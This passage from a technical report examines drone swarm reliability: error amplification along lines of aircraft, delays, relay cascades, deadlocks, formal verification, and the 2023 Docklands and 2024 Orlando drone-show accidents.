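To find the gain at a frequency, one replaces s with jω, where j is the square root of −1, and takes the size of the result. The middle number in the denominator, 6 or 16, sets the damping, which resists overshoot. Both autopilots return their drones to position after a disturbance. But if the leader sways about 1.4 times a second, the first autopilot has a gain of 1.75, so the sway is 16 times as large by the fifth follower. The second has a gain of 0.69 at that frequency, so the sway shrinks to about a seventh of its original size by the fifth follower.

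More damping does not solve the problem for every kind of follower. Seiler, Pant and Hedrick, in *String Instabilities in Formation Flight*, proved a limit for aircraft that steer only by the one ahead. For one direction of movement, and for a follower whose controller leaves no lasting error behind an aircraft at constant speed, the limit is

∫₀^∞ ln|G(ω)| dω/ω² ≥ 0

The logarithm is negative where the gain is below 1 and positive where it is above 1. The integral adds these values over all frequencies, with more weight on slow movements, and the total cannot be negative. No real aircraft can copy very fast movements, so the gain is below 1 at high frequencies. It must therefore be above 1 at some lower frequency to keep the total from being negative. This limit need not apply to followers that allow a small lasting error, but Seiler and colleagues argue that the usual demands for accurate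 tracking cause amplification in those followers too.

In one study, a simulated line of five small helicopters used a controller that another researcher had flown on a real one. The controller worked well for a single helicopter, but in the line, the gain from each follower to the next reached 1.77 for a sway that repeats every five and a half seconds. At that gain, the spacing error grows more than fivefold between the first follower and the fourth.

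To keep the gain below 1 at every frequency, followers usually need more information, such as the leader's data, or a looser spacing rule, such as a distance that grows with speed. *Safety-Critical Formation Control of Non-Holonomic Multi-Robot Systems in Communication-Limited Environments* (2024) describes an experiment in which ground robots achieved strong damping. The leader's speed varied by 0.415 metres per second, that of the two robots behind it by 0.12, and that of the last robot by 0.035. The formation had only four robots, so its longest chain was two followers.

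There is little flight evidence on long lines of aircraft. NASA tested four settings of its formation autopilot, and Allen and colleagues calculated that all four had a peak gain above 1. But *An Overview of Flight Test Results for a Formation Flight Autopilot*, by Hanson, Ryan and colleagues, reports flights with only two F/A-18 jets, too few for an error to grow along a line. Allen and colleagues therefore simulated seven aircraft in light turbulence, using the most cautious setting. Gusts caused most of the movement of the first three aircraft. Further back, amplification caused most of it, and the seventh aircraft swayed by up to 6 metres about every 16 seconds.

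The distances between neighbouring aircraft nevertheless stayed within NASA's target, because neighbours swayed almost in step. Allen and colleagues conclude that a string-unstable design can be acceptable if the line is short and its length is known in advance. A drone swarm that gains members during a mission does not meet that condition.

### What late messages do

Delay can make drones swing back and forth even without a long line. Suppose a drone is 10 metres too far from a hovering neighbour and corrects the whole error once a second. If its information is one second old, it reacts to a gap that it has already closed, and flies too close. If e(t) is the error at second t, k the share of the error it corrects and d the age of the information in seconds, then

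e(t+1) = e(t) − k·e(t−d)

In the table, the drone has been 10 metres too far away for some time. Negative numbers mean that it is too close:

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full correction, current data | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full correction, 1 second old | 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Full correction, 2 seconds old | 10 | 0 | −10 | −20 | −20 | −10 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
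| Half correction, 1 second old | 10 | 5 | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −1.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The drone swings forever if its data is one second old, and the swings grow if the data is two seconds old. If the drone corrects only half the error, it is slower at first, but the swings die out.

Vásárhelyi and colleagues encountered such delays in their outdoor flights. A position took about 0.4 seconds, give or take 0.2, to get from one drone's satellite receiver to another drone's computer, and sometimes messages stopped for seconds. The drones also responded slowly, partly because the team had tuned them not to overshoot. This made each drone more stable, but the flock tended to oscillate. The team compares this to motorway traffic jams that have no visible cause but form because drivers take about a second to react.

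The push that keeps drones apart was the main source of these oscillations. A weak push risks a collision, but a push strong enough to prevent one can make the flock oscillate if the push is delayed. The team therefore made alignment strong. In its simulations, reported in *Flocking algorithm for autonomous flying robots* (2013), delay combined with little alignment produced dangerous oscillations. Stronger alignment reduced them but made the flock take longer to reach its target. Surprisingly, some random noise also reduced the oscillations of a hovering flock.

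Slow response and late messages are separate problems, and faster radios fix only the late messages. *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (2025), which reports outdoor flights near Bordeaux, describes the response with a single number, the time constant τ (tau). If a drone receives a new target position, it covers about 63% of the distance in τ seconds, 63% of the rest in the next τ seconds, and so on. The team estimated τ from real flight paths and used it in its simulations, so that the simulated drones responded as slowly as the real ones.

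Delay can also change the pattern in which a whole swarm moves. Hindes, Edwards and colleagues (2020), in *Unstable oscillations and bistability in delay-coupled swarms*, report that delayed messages can make a group rotate together, both in theory and in experiments. The same swarm with the same delay can often settle into either rotation or ordinary flocking. A brief disturbance might therefore move it from one to the other, and it might not return when the disturbance ends. Hindes and colleagues predicted when this happens in large simulated swarms. *Delay Induced Swarm Pattern Bifurcations in Mixed Reality Experiments* (2020) extends such tests to real robots moving alongside simulated ones, because a laboratory has room for only a few real ones.

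Allen and colleagues found, however, that delay between aircraft does not change the peak amplification in their line. Each drone in a line affects only those behind it, so a late message makes followers copy a movement later but does not make the movement larger. In a flock, drones react to each other, so a late reaction also affects the drone that caused it. The same radio delay may therefore be harmless in a line but dangerous in a flock.

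### When a relay fails

Drones out of each other's radio range can communicate through drones in between, called relays. When a relay fails, its traffic has to take another route. *Pipe Routing with Topology Control for UAV Networks* (2024) warns that fixed relay routes can create bottlenecks, where a few drones carry much of the traffic and their loss breaks the network.

Suppose four relays can each carry 100 messages a second and currently carry 70. If one fails and the others share its traffic equally, each carries about 93. If a second fails, the remaining two would have to carry 140 each, so they overload and fail too. The first failure did no visible harm, but it used up most of the spare capacity. Engineers call it a cascade when each failure causes the next.

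With n equal relays, the network survives m failures only if each relay normally uses no more than (n − m)/n of its capacity. For four relays, the limit is 75% to survive one failure and 50% to survive two. Ten relays running at 70% of capacity could lose three.

This assumes that all surviving relays share the extra traffic, but in a swarm only nearby relays may be able to take it. If the four relays form a ring and the failed one's traffic goes to its two neighbours, each neighbour gets another 35 messages and has to carry 105. Both neighbours fail after a single loss, although the three survivors together could have carried 300 messages.

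Deliberately dropping some messages can stop a cascade. After two failures in the example, the last two relays could carry 200 of the 280 messages if the swarm dropped the other 80. *Capacity-Aware Redistribution Control for Mitigation of Cascading Failures in Networks* (2026) presents a method that calculates the smallest load a network has to drop, then spreads the rest to keep the busiest member as far below its limit as possible. Its simulations use general networks, not drones, and include the difficult case in which two failed members share a surviving neighbour, which then receives extra load from both.

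An overloaded real relay may keep working, but messages queue, arrive late or get lost. It may recover when the traffic falls. Late messages can cause the oscillations described above, so the overload could also disturb the drones' movements.

*UAV Swarm Resilience Assessment Considering Load Balancing* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) included such a middle state in a simulated network of 100 drones with 200 links, where each drone can be normal, overloaded or failed. Drones with more links carry more traffic and have more capacity, and when one fails, its neighbours take over its load. The team removed the best-connected drones first and compared four layouts, averaging the results across 200 generated networks.

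The layout with a few highly connected hubs lost performance fastest. The layout in which every drone had the same number of links held up best because it had no hubs. Repairing every drone did not fully restore performance. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to an uneven load, which arose because they removed drones in order of their number of links but repaired them at random.

The loss of a relay does not always start a cascade. *Reliability- and Connectivity-Constrained Age-of-Information Optimization for UAV Swarm IoT Data Collection* (2026) describes a simulation in which one of four drones collecting data from ground sensors disappeared. The other three took over its sensors, and the data became on average 30% older, but no group of sensors went unserved for longer than allowed. The planning program received notice of the failure immediately, which would not happen in a real swarm.

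Heavier losses can cause a partition, in which the radio network splits into groups that cannot reach one another. In *Multi-hop Differential Topology based Algorithms for Resilient Network of UAV Swarm*, Lin and Ding (2024) simulate swarms in which two drones are linked only if they are within radio range. In one example, losing half the drones splits the network, and in another the survivors end up in seven separate groups. Each group can then reach its own consensus, as in the earlier example of a broken link between drones 2 and 3.

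None of these network studies tested a cascade or a partition in flight. *Phased UAV Swarm Mission Reliability Assessment Considering Cascading Failures* (Ren and Xing, 2026) calculated how a faulty relay affects a two-phase rescue mission, also without flights. Much of the field's research is done this way. *Dependability of UAV-Based Networks and Computing Systems* (Zhang, Furqan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 458 papers and found that optimisation algorithms, modelling and simulation were the most common methods. Lost network connections were the threat discussed most in those papers. The overload calculations are sound, but no one knows how often real swarms operate close enough to their limits for a cascade to occur.

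### More links carry more corrections and more errors

Adding links between drones helps a healthy swarm agree faster, but it also spreads a fault faster. In the three-drone example, suppose that drones 1 and 3 come within range of each other, so that all three exchange headings. If all are healthy, they agree on 40 degrees after one update, whereas in a line they need ten updates to get within a degree of that heading. If drone 3 is stuck at 90 degrees, drone 1's heading reaches 88.7 degrees after ten updates, compared with 66.4 in the line.

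A drone with more neighbours is less influenced by each one, as in the earlier example of a hovering drone. A 60-degree error in one heading shifts the average of two neighbours by 30 degrees, but the average of ten by only 6. However, the faulty drone then affects ten others instead of two. Extra links therefore help more against small, random errors, which tend to cancel out, than against one large error that persists.

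Drones flying in a line involve a similar choice about whether to send the leader's data to every follower. Doing so stops errors from growing along the line, as Seiler and colleagues point out. But if the leader's position is wrong, every follower receives the error directly, including those that would otherwise have steered only by a healthy aircraft ahead.

Extra links between relays provide routes around a failed drone, but also more ways for its load to reach drones that are already busy. The arrangement of the links matters as well as their number. All four layouts in the 100-drone simulation had 200 links, but the layout with hubs lost performance much sooner than the one that spread its links evenly.

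## How do sound local rules produce unwanted group behaviour, and can tests find it?

Most of the problems described so far began with a fault, a delay or an overload, but a swarm can also go wrong when every drone works as designed and every message arrives on time. Each rule makes sense for the drone that follows it, but together the drones end up in a state that nobody wants.

### Deadlock at a gap

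Suppose two drones approach a gap in a wall from opposite sides, and the gap is wide enough for only one. Each follows the rule "if another drone is about to enter the gap, wait until it has passed". The rule prevents collisions and works well when one drone arrives first. If both arrive together, both wait forever. This is a deadlock, a state in which drones block each other and no rule makes any of them move.

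Deadlocks are common in decentralised collision avoidance, according to *Contingency Model-based Control (CMC) for Communicationless Cooperative Collision Avoidance in Robot Swarms* (2025). Its simulated robots avoided each other without any visible flaw, but occasionally one got stuck behind others. Symmetric layouts and certain obstacle shapes make this more likely, so the designers randomised the starting positions in one of their tests. Randomising makes deadlocks rarer in the test, but real drones may still meet in symmetric layouts.

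In the earlier example of a hovering neighbour, a drone stopped because the push and pull on it cancelled out. The method in *Collision Risk Quantification and Conflict Resolution in Trajectory Tracking* (2025) deals with the same kind of balance by making the robot turn slightly left or right.

Designers can also add a right-of-way rule, for example that the robot on the right goes first, or let robots reserve the gap in order of arrival. *LiveNet* (2024) criticises such rules because they disturb the robots' movement more than necessary and often fail when another robot does not cooperate. *LIVEPOINT* (2025) proposes that a robot change its speed slightly when it detects a coming deadlock. The earlier it does so, the smaller the change can be. If two drones are both 10 metres from a 2-metre-long gap, one has to fly 12 metres to clear the gap before the other flies 10 metres to reach it,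 so it needs to be only 20% faster. At 1 metre, it would have to be three times as fast.

Random waiting times help too. If two drones each wait a random whole number of seconds, from one to five, before trying the gap, they pick the same time in one case out of five, and do so three times in a row in only one case out of 125. Until they pick different times, they may repeatedly start and stop. Engineers call this a livelock, because the drones keep acting but make no progress. Balázs and colleagues note that position errors also help two drones meeting head-on to settle which way each should turn.

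### Congestion

A narrow passage can hold up a swarm even if the drones agree on who goes first. Suppose they fly through a gap one behind another, and each keeps enough distance to stop if the drone ahead stops dead. Balázs and colleagues assumed in their simulations that a drone reacts after 1 second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. With a safety margin of 3 metres, drones flying at v metres per second then need a spacing, in metres, of

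s = 3 + v + v²/12

and v/s drones pass every second. At 3 metres per second, that is about 27 drones a minute. At 6 metres per second it is 30, and at 12 it is 27 again, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed. No speed gets more than 30 drones a minute through the gap. If 40 arrive every minute, the queue grows by ten a minute, although each drone is flying correctly.

Crowding also limits traffic in open space. Balázs and colleagues simulated 100 drones that crossed a square at up to 8 metres per second, each heading for random points on its edges. Arrivals peaked at nearly two per second when the square's sides were 275 metres long. In a larger square, the drones flew more directly but had further to go. In a smaller one, they lost so much speed avoiding each other that fewer arrived.

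Spreading the drones over three layers helped in crowded conditions, but five layers added less, because all the drones still had to return to the same level to reach their destinations. Balázs and colleagues compare this with ordinary air traffic, where airports are a tighter bottleneck than the airspace above them.

### Splitting around an obstacle

Reynolds valued a flock's ability to divide around an obstacle, but the separated groups may not rejoin. Suppose ten drones with a radio range of 50 metres fly north at 5 metres per second towards a building 60 metres wide. The obstacle rule turns five drones left and five right, each by 20 degrees.

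Once past the building, the two groups are out of each other's range. Within each group all the headings agree, so the alignment rule makes no correction, and the groups keep moving apart at 3.4 metres per second. Each drone still has four neighbours at the right distance and detects nothing wrong. A shared goal, as in Olfati-Saber's formula, would bring the groups back together, but drones that steer only by their neighbours have none.

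### Sudden loss of order

In the Vicsek model, described earlier, members align with their neighbours but make random errors. The order parameter, vₐ, measures how closely their directions agree. It is the length of their summed velocities divided by the length that sum would have if they all moved the same way. If 90 drones fly north and ten fly south, vₐ is 0.8. If 100 drones fly in random directions, vₐ is usually about 0.1 rather than 0, because their velocities rarely cancel out exactly.

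Order falls more steeply as the noise η approaches a critical value, η_c. Vicsek and colleagues found that vₐ is roughly proportional to (η_c − η)^0.45 just below η_c. By this formula, vₐ falls by almost two thirds when the noise rises from 10% below the critical value to 1% below it. A swarm that flew well in a moderate wind may therefore lose its common direction in a slightly stronger one.

Density can also have a threshold. Suppose 100 drones fly in a square grid, 40 metres apart, with a radio range of 45 metres. Each aligns with its neighbours once a second and makes a random error of up to 10 degrees. The errors largely cancel out, and vₐ stays close to 1. If the spacing grows to 46 metres, every link breaks at once. Each drone's errors then build up independently, and vₐ falls by about 0.5% every second, reaching 0.74 after one minute and 0.24 after five.

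In a real swarm the distances vary, so the links would break less abruptly. Hildmann, Nockerts and colleagues, in *How the engineering of Swarming Behaviors could be drawing on Social Sciences*, expect that a swarm's performance would decline steadily as its radio range shrinks until, at some point, the swarm falls apart. They did not measure this point, but they recommend that designers test swarms at different densities, radio ranges and noise levels to find where small changes have large effects.

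### Surprising or impossible to predict?

A group behaviour is surprising if the swarm's designers did not foresee it, but it is impossible to predict only if no calculation from the rules and the conditions could have revealed it. The deadlock, the queue, the split and the broken grid may surprise designers, but each can be predicted with a few lines of arithmetic.

The Vicsek model predicts whether a leaderless flock will settle on a common direction, which is usually what a designer needs to know. Nobody can predict which direction that will be, because it depends on random errors.

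There is also a mathematical limit to what can be verified. Lomuscio and Pirovano, in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, point out that it is undecidable in general whether a swarm whose members make random choices has a given property at every possible size. No single procedure can answer this correctly for all such swarms, though that does not make any particular swarm unpredictable. Their own method gives an answer in some cases, and they applied it to robots that move along a track and robots that forage for food.

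For a narrower class of swarms, those that fit their formal model, Kouvaros and Lomuscio present a procedure in *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* that correctly decides whether a swarm has a given emergent property. The evidence therefore shows that group behaviour is often surprising and sometimes takes a great deal of computation to predict, but it does not show that the behaviour is unpredictable in principle.

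### Is a dependable swarm a contradiction?

Engineers normally check a system's behaviour against its design, but a swarm's design describes only the individual members. Some critics conclude that nobody can guarantee what the group will do and that "dependable swarm" is a contradiction in terms. Winfield and Nembrini reply that swarms should, in principle, be no harder to validate than other complex systems. They add that simple robots with few rules are comparatively easy to analyse, but concede that most of the tools for this work did not exist when they wrote, in 2005.

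Winfield, Harper and Nembrini argue in *Towards the Application of Swarm Intelligence in Safety Critical Systems* that a design error in the swarm as a whole can only be an error in the specification, the list of what the group should do. They reason that the group has no program of its own that could contain a mistake. The specification might contradict itself, leave something out or demand what no set of robots could achieve.

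The two drones at the gap are a counterexample. The specification "both get through without colliding" is consistent and achievable, and each drone does what its designer intended. The mistake is in the choice of rules, and it appears only when the drones meet. Winfield and colleagues also wrote that swarms get their tolerance of faults "for free", but Bjerknes and Winfield's later experiments with failed robots contradicted this.

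### Listing hazards and checking every case

In hazard analysis, the least technical method, engineers list what could go wrong. They can do this for a swarm of any size before building it, but they get judgements without probabilities. Winfield and Nembrini point out that there is no formal method for finding hazards, so people have to brainstorm. Their analysis of six hazards started from faults in single robots, so it omits deadlock between healthy robots.

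Formal verification is stricter than simulation, which tests only the runs that somebody carries out. Engineers write the wanted behaviour in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, and describe the swarm as a set of possible states and the moves between them. A program called a model checker then examines every possible sequence of moves. If one breaks the requirement, the program prints it as a counterexample.

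Dixon, Winfield and colleagues, in *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, applied this to a rule for keeping robots together by radio. Under this alpha algorithm, a robot moves forward while it has enough neighbours in range. If it has too few, it turns round, and when it regains contact it turns in a random direction. The requirement for each robot i was

□◇cᵢ

where cᵢ means "robot i is in contact with enough others", □ means "always" and ◇ means "at some later time". Together they say that a robot may lose contact but must always regain it eventually.

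The team placed the robots on a small grid where a robot leaving on one side re-enters on the opposite side. Each robot could detect others in the eight squares around it and needed one neighbour. When all the robots moved at the same time, the requirement held for two robots but failed for three. In one counterexample, two robots travel north in the same column, one directly behind the other, while the third heads south. The third loses contact after one step, turns round and follows the others, but stays two squares behind them forever. The other two have each other as neighbours, so neither turns back.

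Neither doubling the radio range nor requiring two neighbours instead of one solved the problem. The team reproduced the counterexamples in an ordinary simulation, which confirmed that the flaw was real. The study therefore shows that the method can find such a flaw, although the designer of the alpha algorithm already knew of this one and had overcome it in a later version.

The result also depends on the model's simplifications. When the model let robots move in turns or at very different rates, even two robots could lose each other permanently. Dixon and colleagues rejected those versions because the real robots move at almost the same speed and check their contact several times per step. The requirement can also miss a split swarm. With four or more robots, it would still hold if the swarm separated into pairs, because every robot would have a neighbour. The drones that divided around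 the building would therefore pass this check.

The main obstacle is the number of states. A robot on an n × n grid has n² possible positions, four directions and two modes of movement, so r robots have

(8n²)ʳ

possible states. On a 5 × 5 grid, that is 40,000 states for two robots, 8 million for three and 1.6 billion for four. Ten robots would have about 10²³. Engineers call this state explosion, and it kept Dixon and colleagues to two or three robots.

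One remedy is to count how many robots are in each state without recording which ones they are. If each robot can be in one of six states, 100 robots have about 6 × 10⁷⁷ combinations, but only about 97 million different counts. In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio use this idea to check a small model whose result applies to a swarm of any size, and they test the method on the alpha algorithm. The method requires the robots to be interchangeable.

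Researchers have also used model checking on aircraft. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Ant-Based Positionless Swarming*, Gainer, Dixon and Hustadt modelled small fixed-wing drones that look for a person up to 500 metres away and form a radio link back to base. With five drones, the chance of reaching the person within 30 minutes ranged from 98% to 4%, depending on where the person was. The team could check every case only for five, six or seven drones, so they used random samples for up to 20.

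Gainer and colleagues also assumed that the drones fly at different heights and so never collide. In the earlier simulations on which the model was based, 2.6% of 7,500 drones collided. The calculation helps an operator decide how many drones to send, but it does not measure how safely they will fly.

These results refute the claim that a dependable swarm is a contradiction. Engineers could specify the group behaviour separately and check it, even though no robot's program contained it. Winfield and Nembrini's claim that swarms are no harder to validate than other complex systems has weaker support. State explosion also affects ordinary software, but it limited an exhaustive check of the alpha algorithm to three very simple robots.

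### Simulations, searches and flights

In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024), Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues combined model checking with simulations and physical tests. Five wheeled robots searched at random for three carriers in a mock cloakroom, a square arena with sides of 3.7 metres. No robot was allowed in a red zone beside the fire exit, and at most one in an amber zone around it. The team ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator, ten in a detailed one and five with real robots, each lasting 200 seconds. They used the simulation data to build a model for PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities.

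All three kinds of trial showed that the swarm broke the fire-exit rule. The real robots broke it for longer than the detailed simulation had suggested:

| Average time per trial | Detailed simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |
| One robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |

These times are rough because there were only five physical trials, and the tracking cameras lost sight of the robots 10% to 21% of the time. The simulation correctly predicted the problem but underestimated it, especially the crowding in the amber zone.

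Abeywickrama and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they present this as emergent behaviour that nobody could predict from the robots' programs alone. Even a single robot wandering at random, with no information about the fire exit, would probably enter the red zone. The PRISM model also came from averaged simulation data, so the check covered only what the simulations recorded, not everything the robots could do.

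In the simple simulator, the robots spent more time avoiding things than searching, picking up or delivering. This wasted effort depends more clearly on interaction. The team warns that the avoidance could turn into a livelock and plans to add random time limits to it.

Large simulations can cover far bigger swarms and show how often something happens, but they cannot prove that it never will. If no collision occurs in n independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence, or three per thousand after a thousand runs. To support the target of one crash in 10 million flight hours that Giacomossi and colleagues set for a single drone, engineers would need about 30 million simulated hours without a crash, in a simulator that includes every important cause of crashes.

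An automated search makes better use of each run by looking for failures deliberately. Yao and colleagues' programs searched for collisions this way in swarms of up to 15 drones. A similar program could look for starting positions that lead to deadlock in a healthy swarm. Such a search can prove that a weakness exists but not that there is none, because it may miss the cases that fail.

Results for one swarm size may not hold for another. When Balázs and colleagues increased their simulated swarm from 100 to 5,000 drones at the same density, average progress towards the destinations hardly changed, but dangerously close encounters rose about 270-fold, or about fivefold per drone. A test with 100 drones that measured only progress would have missed this increase.

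Flight tests include the wind, hardware and radio conditions that a simulator may get wrong. Over the years, the Budapest group increased its flights from ten drones to a hundred. In the largest flight, the drones progressed at an average of 3.57 metres per second, close to the 3.52 in a simulation with the same settings, but some came closer together than the designers considered safe.

A successful flight is also a small sample. The published records of that flight cover 97 drones for 400 seconds, or about 11 drone-hours. By the 3/n rule, those records alone cannot rule out a collision every three or four drone-hours. Flight tests with progressively larger swarms are a good way to find unexpected problems early, but they cannot show that a failure is rare enough for flights over people.

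### Organising the evidence: AERoS

Because each method covers only part of the problem, engineers need a way to combine the results. *AERoS* sets out a process for this, adapted from safety guidance for machine learning. It starts from hazards to the whole swarm, such as a group of robots blocking an exit, and has six stages:

1. Engineers describe the robots, their surroundings and the wanted group behaviour, and identify the hazards.
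2. They turn the hazards into measurable safety requirements, which an expert reviews and a simulation tests.
3. They decide which conditions and faults the tests must cover, and what information each robot may use.
4. They design the robots' rules and test how well the group performs.
5. They verify each requirement with a suitable method. For motor faults this may be simulation or a physical test, and for the time that robots spend standing still it may be model checking.
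6. They install the rules on real robots, record where they expect reality to differ from the tests, and try the swarm in realistic conditions with a way to shut all of it down.

At each stage, the engineers also write an argument that connects the evidence to a safety claim. Together these arguments form the swarm's safety case. If a later stage reveals a problem, the engineers return to an earlier one.

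The example requirements for a cloakroom could be used to catch unwanted group behaviour. At any time, fewer than 10% of the robots may have been still for 10 seconds or more outside the delivery area. Checking this limit would reveal a deadlock, whichever rule caused it. Another requirement is that, when nothing is faulty, collisions at over half a metre per second happen less than once a day. The engineers set separate limits for normal operation, for expected faults and for the worst acceptable case.

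Such limits need care when the swarm changes size. The 10% rule allows nine stationary robots in a swarm of 100 but none in a swarm of five. A percentage can also miss a serious local problem. In a swarm of 100, the two drones at the gap could wait forever without breaking the rule. *AERoS* covers this case by also requiring every robot outside the delivery area to move at least once every 100 seconds.

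The process applies to flying swarms in principle, but its published example uses ground robots and does not cover all six stages in full. The process also excludes robots that learn, so designers who use learned policies would need other guidance. It helps engineers avoid overlooking a hazard or a test condition, but it does not specify how many tests are enough.

### What approval covers

Aviation standards for drones focus on the individual aircraft and its operation. *A Zero-Trust Approach to Autonomic Swarm Security, Resilience, and Safety*, a white paper from the security research centre SSRC, lists the main ones. ASTM committee F38's standards cover airworthiness, system performance and flight operations. ISO 21384-3 covers hazards, risk assessment, operating procedures, reliability and maintenance.

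The European Union Aviation Safety Agency uses the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) to evaluate a particular use of a drone. The applicant describes the planned flight, assesses the danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft, and shows that the safeguards match the risk.

These questions matter for every drone in a swarm, but they do not cover how the drones affect each other. Both drones at the gap could be airworthy, well maintained and operated by a trained person, and still deadlock. A swarm of 100 drones has 4,950 pairs that might interact, and assessing each drone by itself examines none of them. The United States and the European Union are developing systems to manage drone traffic, but these address how separate operators can share the same airspace, which is a different problem.

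*AERoS* found in 2023 that existing robot standards addressed the safety of individual robots, not of the swarm. It also says the usual sequence of requirements, design, construction and testing is unlikely to suit systems with emergent behaviour. SSRC agrees that assurance has to extend to the group. *AERoS* is three years old and the SSRC white paper is undated, so neither settles what regulators require of a swarm in 2026. An operator has to ask the national aviation authority which rules apply.

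Where no standard sets limits for the group, an authority could approve a swarm only for the number of drones, spacing and weather that the operator has tested. Approval for 20 drones would then not automatically extend to 100, even if all the drones were identical.

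## What have accidents with large drone fleets shown?

The best-documented accidents with large groups of drones all involve scripted fleets flying light shows. Those drones do not react to one another, so the accidents provide no evidence about consensus, auctions or other decentralised decisions. However, drones in a decentralised swarm, like those in a scripted fleet, can share the same wind, radio network, software and settings, and hundreds of them may start a failsafe at the same moment.

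### Docklands: 500 drones in too much wind

On the evening of 14 July 2023, an Australian company launched 500 drones for a light show over Victoria Harbour in Docklands, Melbourne, and lost 427 in the water. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reconstructed the flight from a recording of the pilot's screen, harbour cameras and the drones' logs. It published its findings in July 2025 as *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm* (RPA stands for remotely piloted aircraft).

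Each drone was a 725-gram quadcopter, 36 centimetres across, that followed a list of timed waypoints. The plan brought drones within about 1.5 metres of each other. They had no sensors for avoiding collisions, so they relied on each drone keeping to its planned position and timing. A reference receiver on the ground made their satellite positioning accurate to centimetres. The pilot's computer, or ground station, reported a drone as out of position only when it was more than 0.8 metres from its target, so two drones at the closest spacing could drift together and collide before either was reported.

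The manufacturer's wind limit was 8 metres per second. Thirteen minutes before launch, the crew measured 7 on the ground, and the pilot pointed out that the wind would probably be stronger at the show's altitude. Nobody took another reading. The forecast for an airport 11 kilometres away was 9 metres per second, with gusts of 14. The operator's wind plan allowed the crew to send up one drone first to test the conditions, but the checklists did not mention this option and the crew did not use it.

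The pilot was also short of time. The port authority had closed the harbour for only 15 minutes, and the pilot spent 18 of the last 30 minutes before launch working out how to move the show clear of a boat's mast. The last item on the checklist asked how confident the pilot felt. The recorded answer was "terrified". The launch followed about a minute later:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:30:15 | The pilot gives the launch command. After a ten-second countdown, the drones begin to rise into ten layers of 50. |
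| 18:30:42 | The copilot notices more than 50 drones out of position. |
| 18:31:05 | The pilot warns people nearby that drones might fall on them. |
| 18:31:11 | The fleet automatically sets off towards the show area. |
| 18:31:33 | The pilot sees drones at the top falling into one another. |
| 18:31:43 | The pilot orders the fleet to hold position, but the command fails because the pilot has not selected any drones. |
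| 18:31:48 | A second hold command reaches every connected drone. The first autopilot failure appears on the screen. |
| 18:32:24 | The pilot tells the copilot to stop the motors of a drone that is flying away. |
| 18:32:30 to 18:32:50 | The ground station loses connection to almost 400 drones. |
| 18:40:11 | The last working drone returns to the launch site. |

The wind exceeded the limit within seconds of take-off. As the fleet moved out over the harbour, the measured wind rose from 8.3 to 18.5 metres per second in 40 seconds. The wind's force grows with the square of its speed, so at 18.5 metres per second it pushed on the drones about five times as hard as it would at the limit.

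The ground station displayed the wind speed in a corner of the screen throughout the flight, but neither pilot knew about this function, which a software update had added. The software had no alarm for excessive wind. Both pilots told the ATSB that they would have ended the show if they had seen the wind speed.

The manufacturer's analysis found up to 397 drones out of position at once. Logs from drones that stayed dry recorded motors at full power and tilts of up to 53 degrees. A quadcopter tilts to push against the wind, but at 53 degrees only 60% of its thrust holds it up. The drones could not both stay in place and keep their height, so they sank slowly into the harbour.

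The hold command therefore required the drones to hold position, which the wind prevented. The ATSB's summary attributes most of the descents to failsafe modes, but the detailed evidence in its report better supports the manufacturer's explanation. Most drones were still in hold mode when they lost connection, and the recording contained no sign that they had switched to landing.

The ATSB describes errors that "cascaded", but most of the drones struggled with the same wind, and the errors multiplied as the fleet flew into stronger wind. Failures can also spread when a falling drone knocks down the one beneath it, and cameras recorded drones from the upper layers dropping into the lower ones. The ATSB ruled out false satellite signals because the positions on the screen matched the camera footage. It also found no sign that an outsider had taken control.

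Nobody was hurt, but the safety margin was too small. The operator's own rules required 70 metres between the fence around the flying area and the public, and the pilot had left only 47 to 54 metres to a public jetty. With wind at twice the limit, the same calculation gives a distance of more than 100 metres.

### Why the pilot could not call the whole fleet back

Each drone had a return mode that flew it back to a position above the launch site. The pilot used this mode for individual drones with serious errors. According to the ATSB, ordering the whole fleet to return would probably have caused many collisions, because the drones could not detect obstacles.

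During a show, the paths of two drones may cross safely because one passes the crossing point before the other. A return command overrides this timing, and all the drones set off at once from wherever they are towards the same small area. If two drones have swapped sides during the show and are equally far from the point where their routes home cross, they reach it at the same moment. A fleet of 500 drones has 124,750 pairs that could meet in this way.

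Landing on the spot keeps the drones' routes from crossing, but at Docklands the drones were over water and could not float. At least 11 drones crossed the geofence, a virtual boundary around the flying area. A drone that crossed it turned back automatically, but if it stayed outside, its motors stopped and it fell.

The operator now sends up single drones to measure the wind before a show, requires two approved pilots, and has set several points during the launch at which the crew must decide whether to continue. The ATSB recommended that the manufacturer add a wind alarm, and the manufacturer was considering it.

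### Orlando: a wrong setting in calm weather

On 21 December 2024, the company Sky Elements flew a Christmas drone show over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. The sky was clear and the wind was only about 3 metres per second. Drones collided soon after take-off, and one struck a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest, leaving him in need of open-heart surgery.

According to the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), about five of the 500 drones did not accept their launch data during preparations, so the crew restarted the whole fleet and withdrew two drones that were still not ready. At take-off, the layers rose unevenly. Nobody had sent the drones the file with their final flight paths. As the drones moved into their first figure, they changed position and height and collided.

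The NTSB published its final report on 15 September 2026. WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), a local radio station's account of the findings, emphasises an earlier mistake, which left the centre of the show in the software about 5 metres from its intended place. As a result, the software assigned drones to the wrong flight paths, and some paths crossed during take-off. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to position this centre over the drones' actual location.

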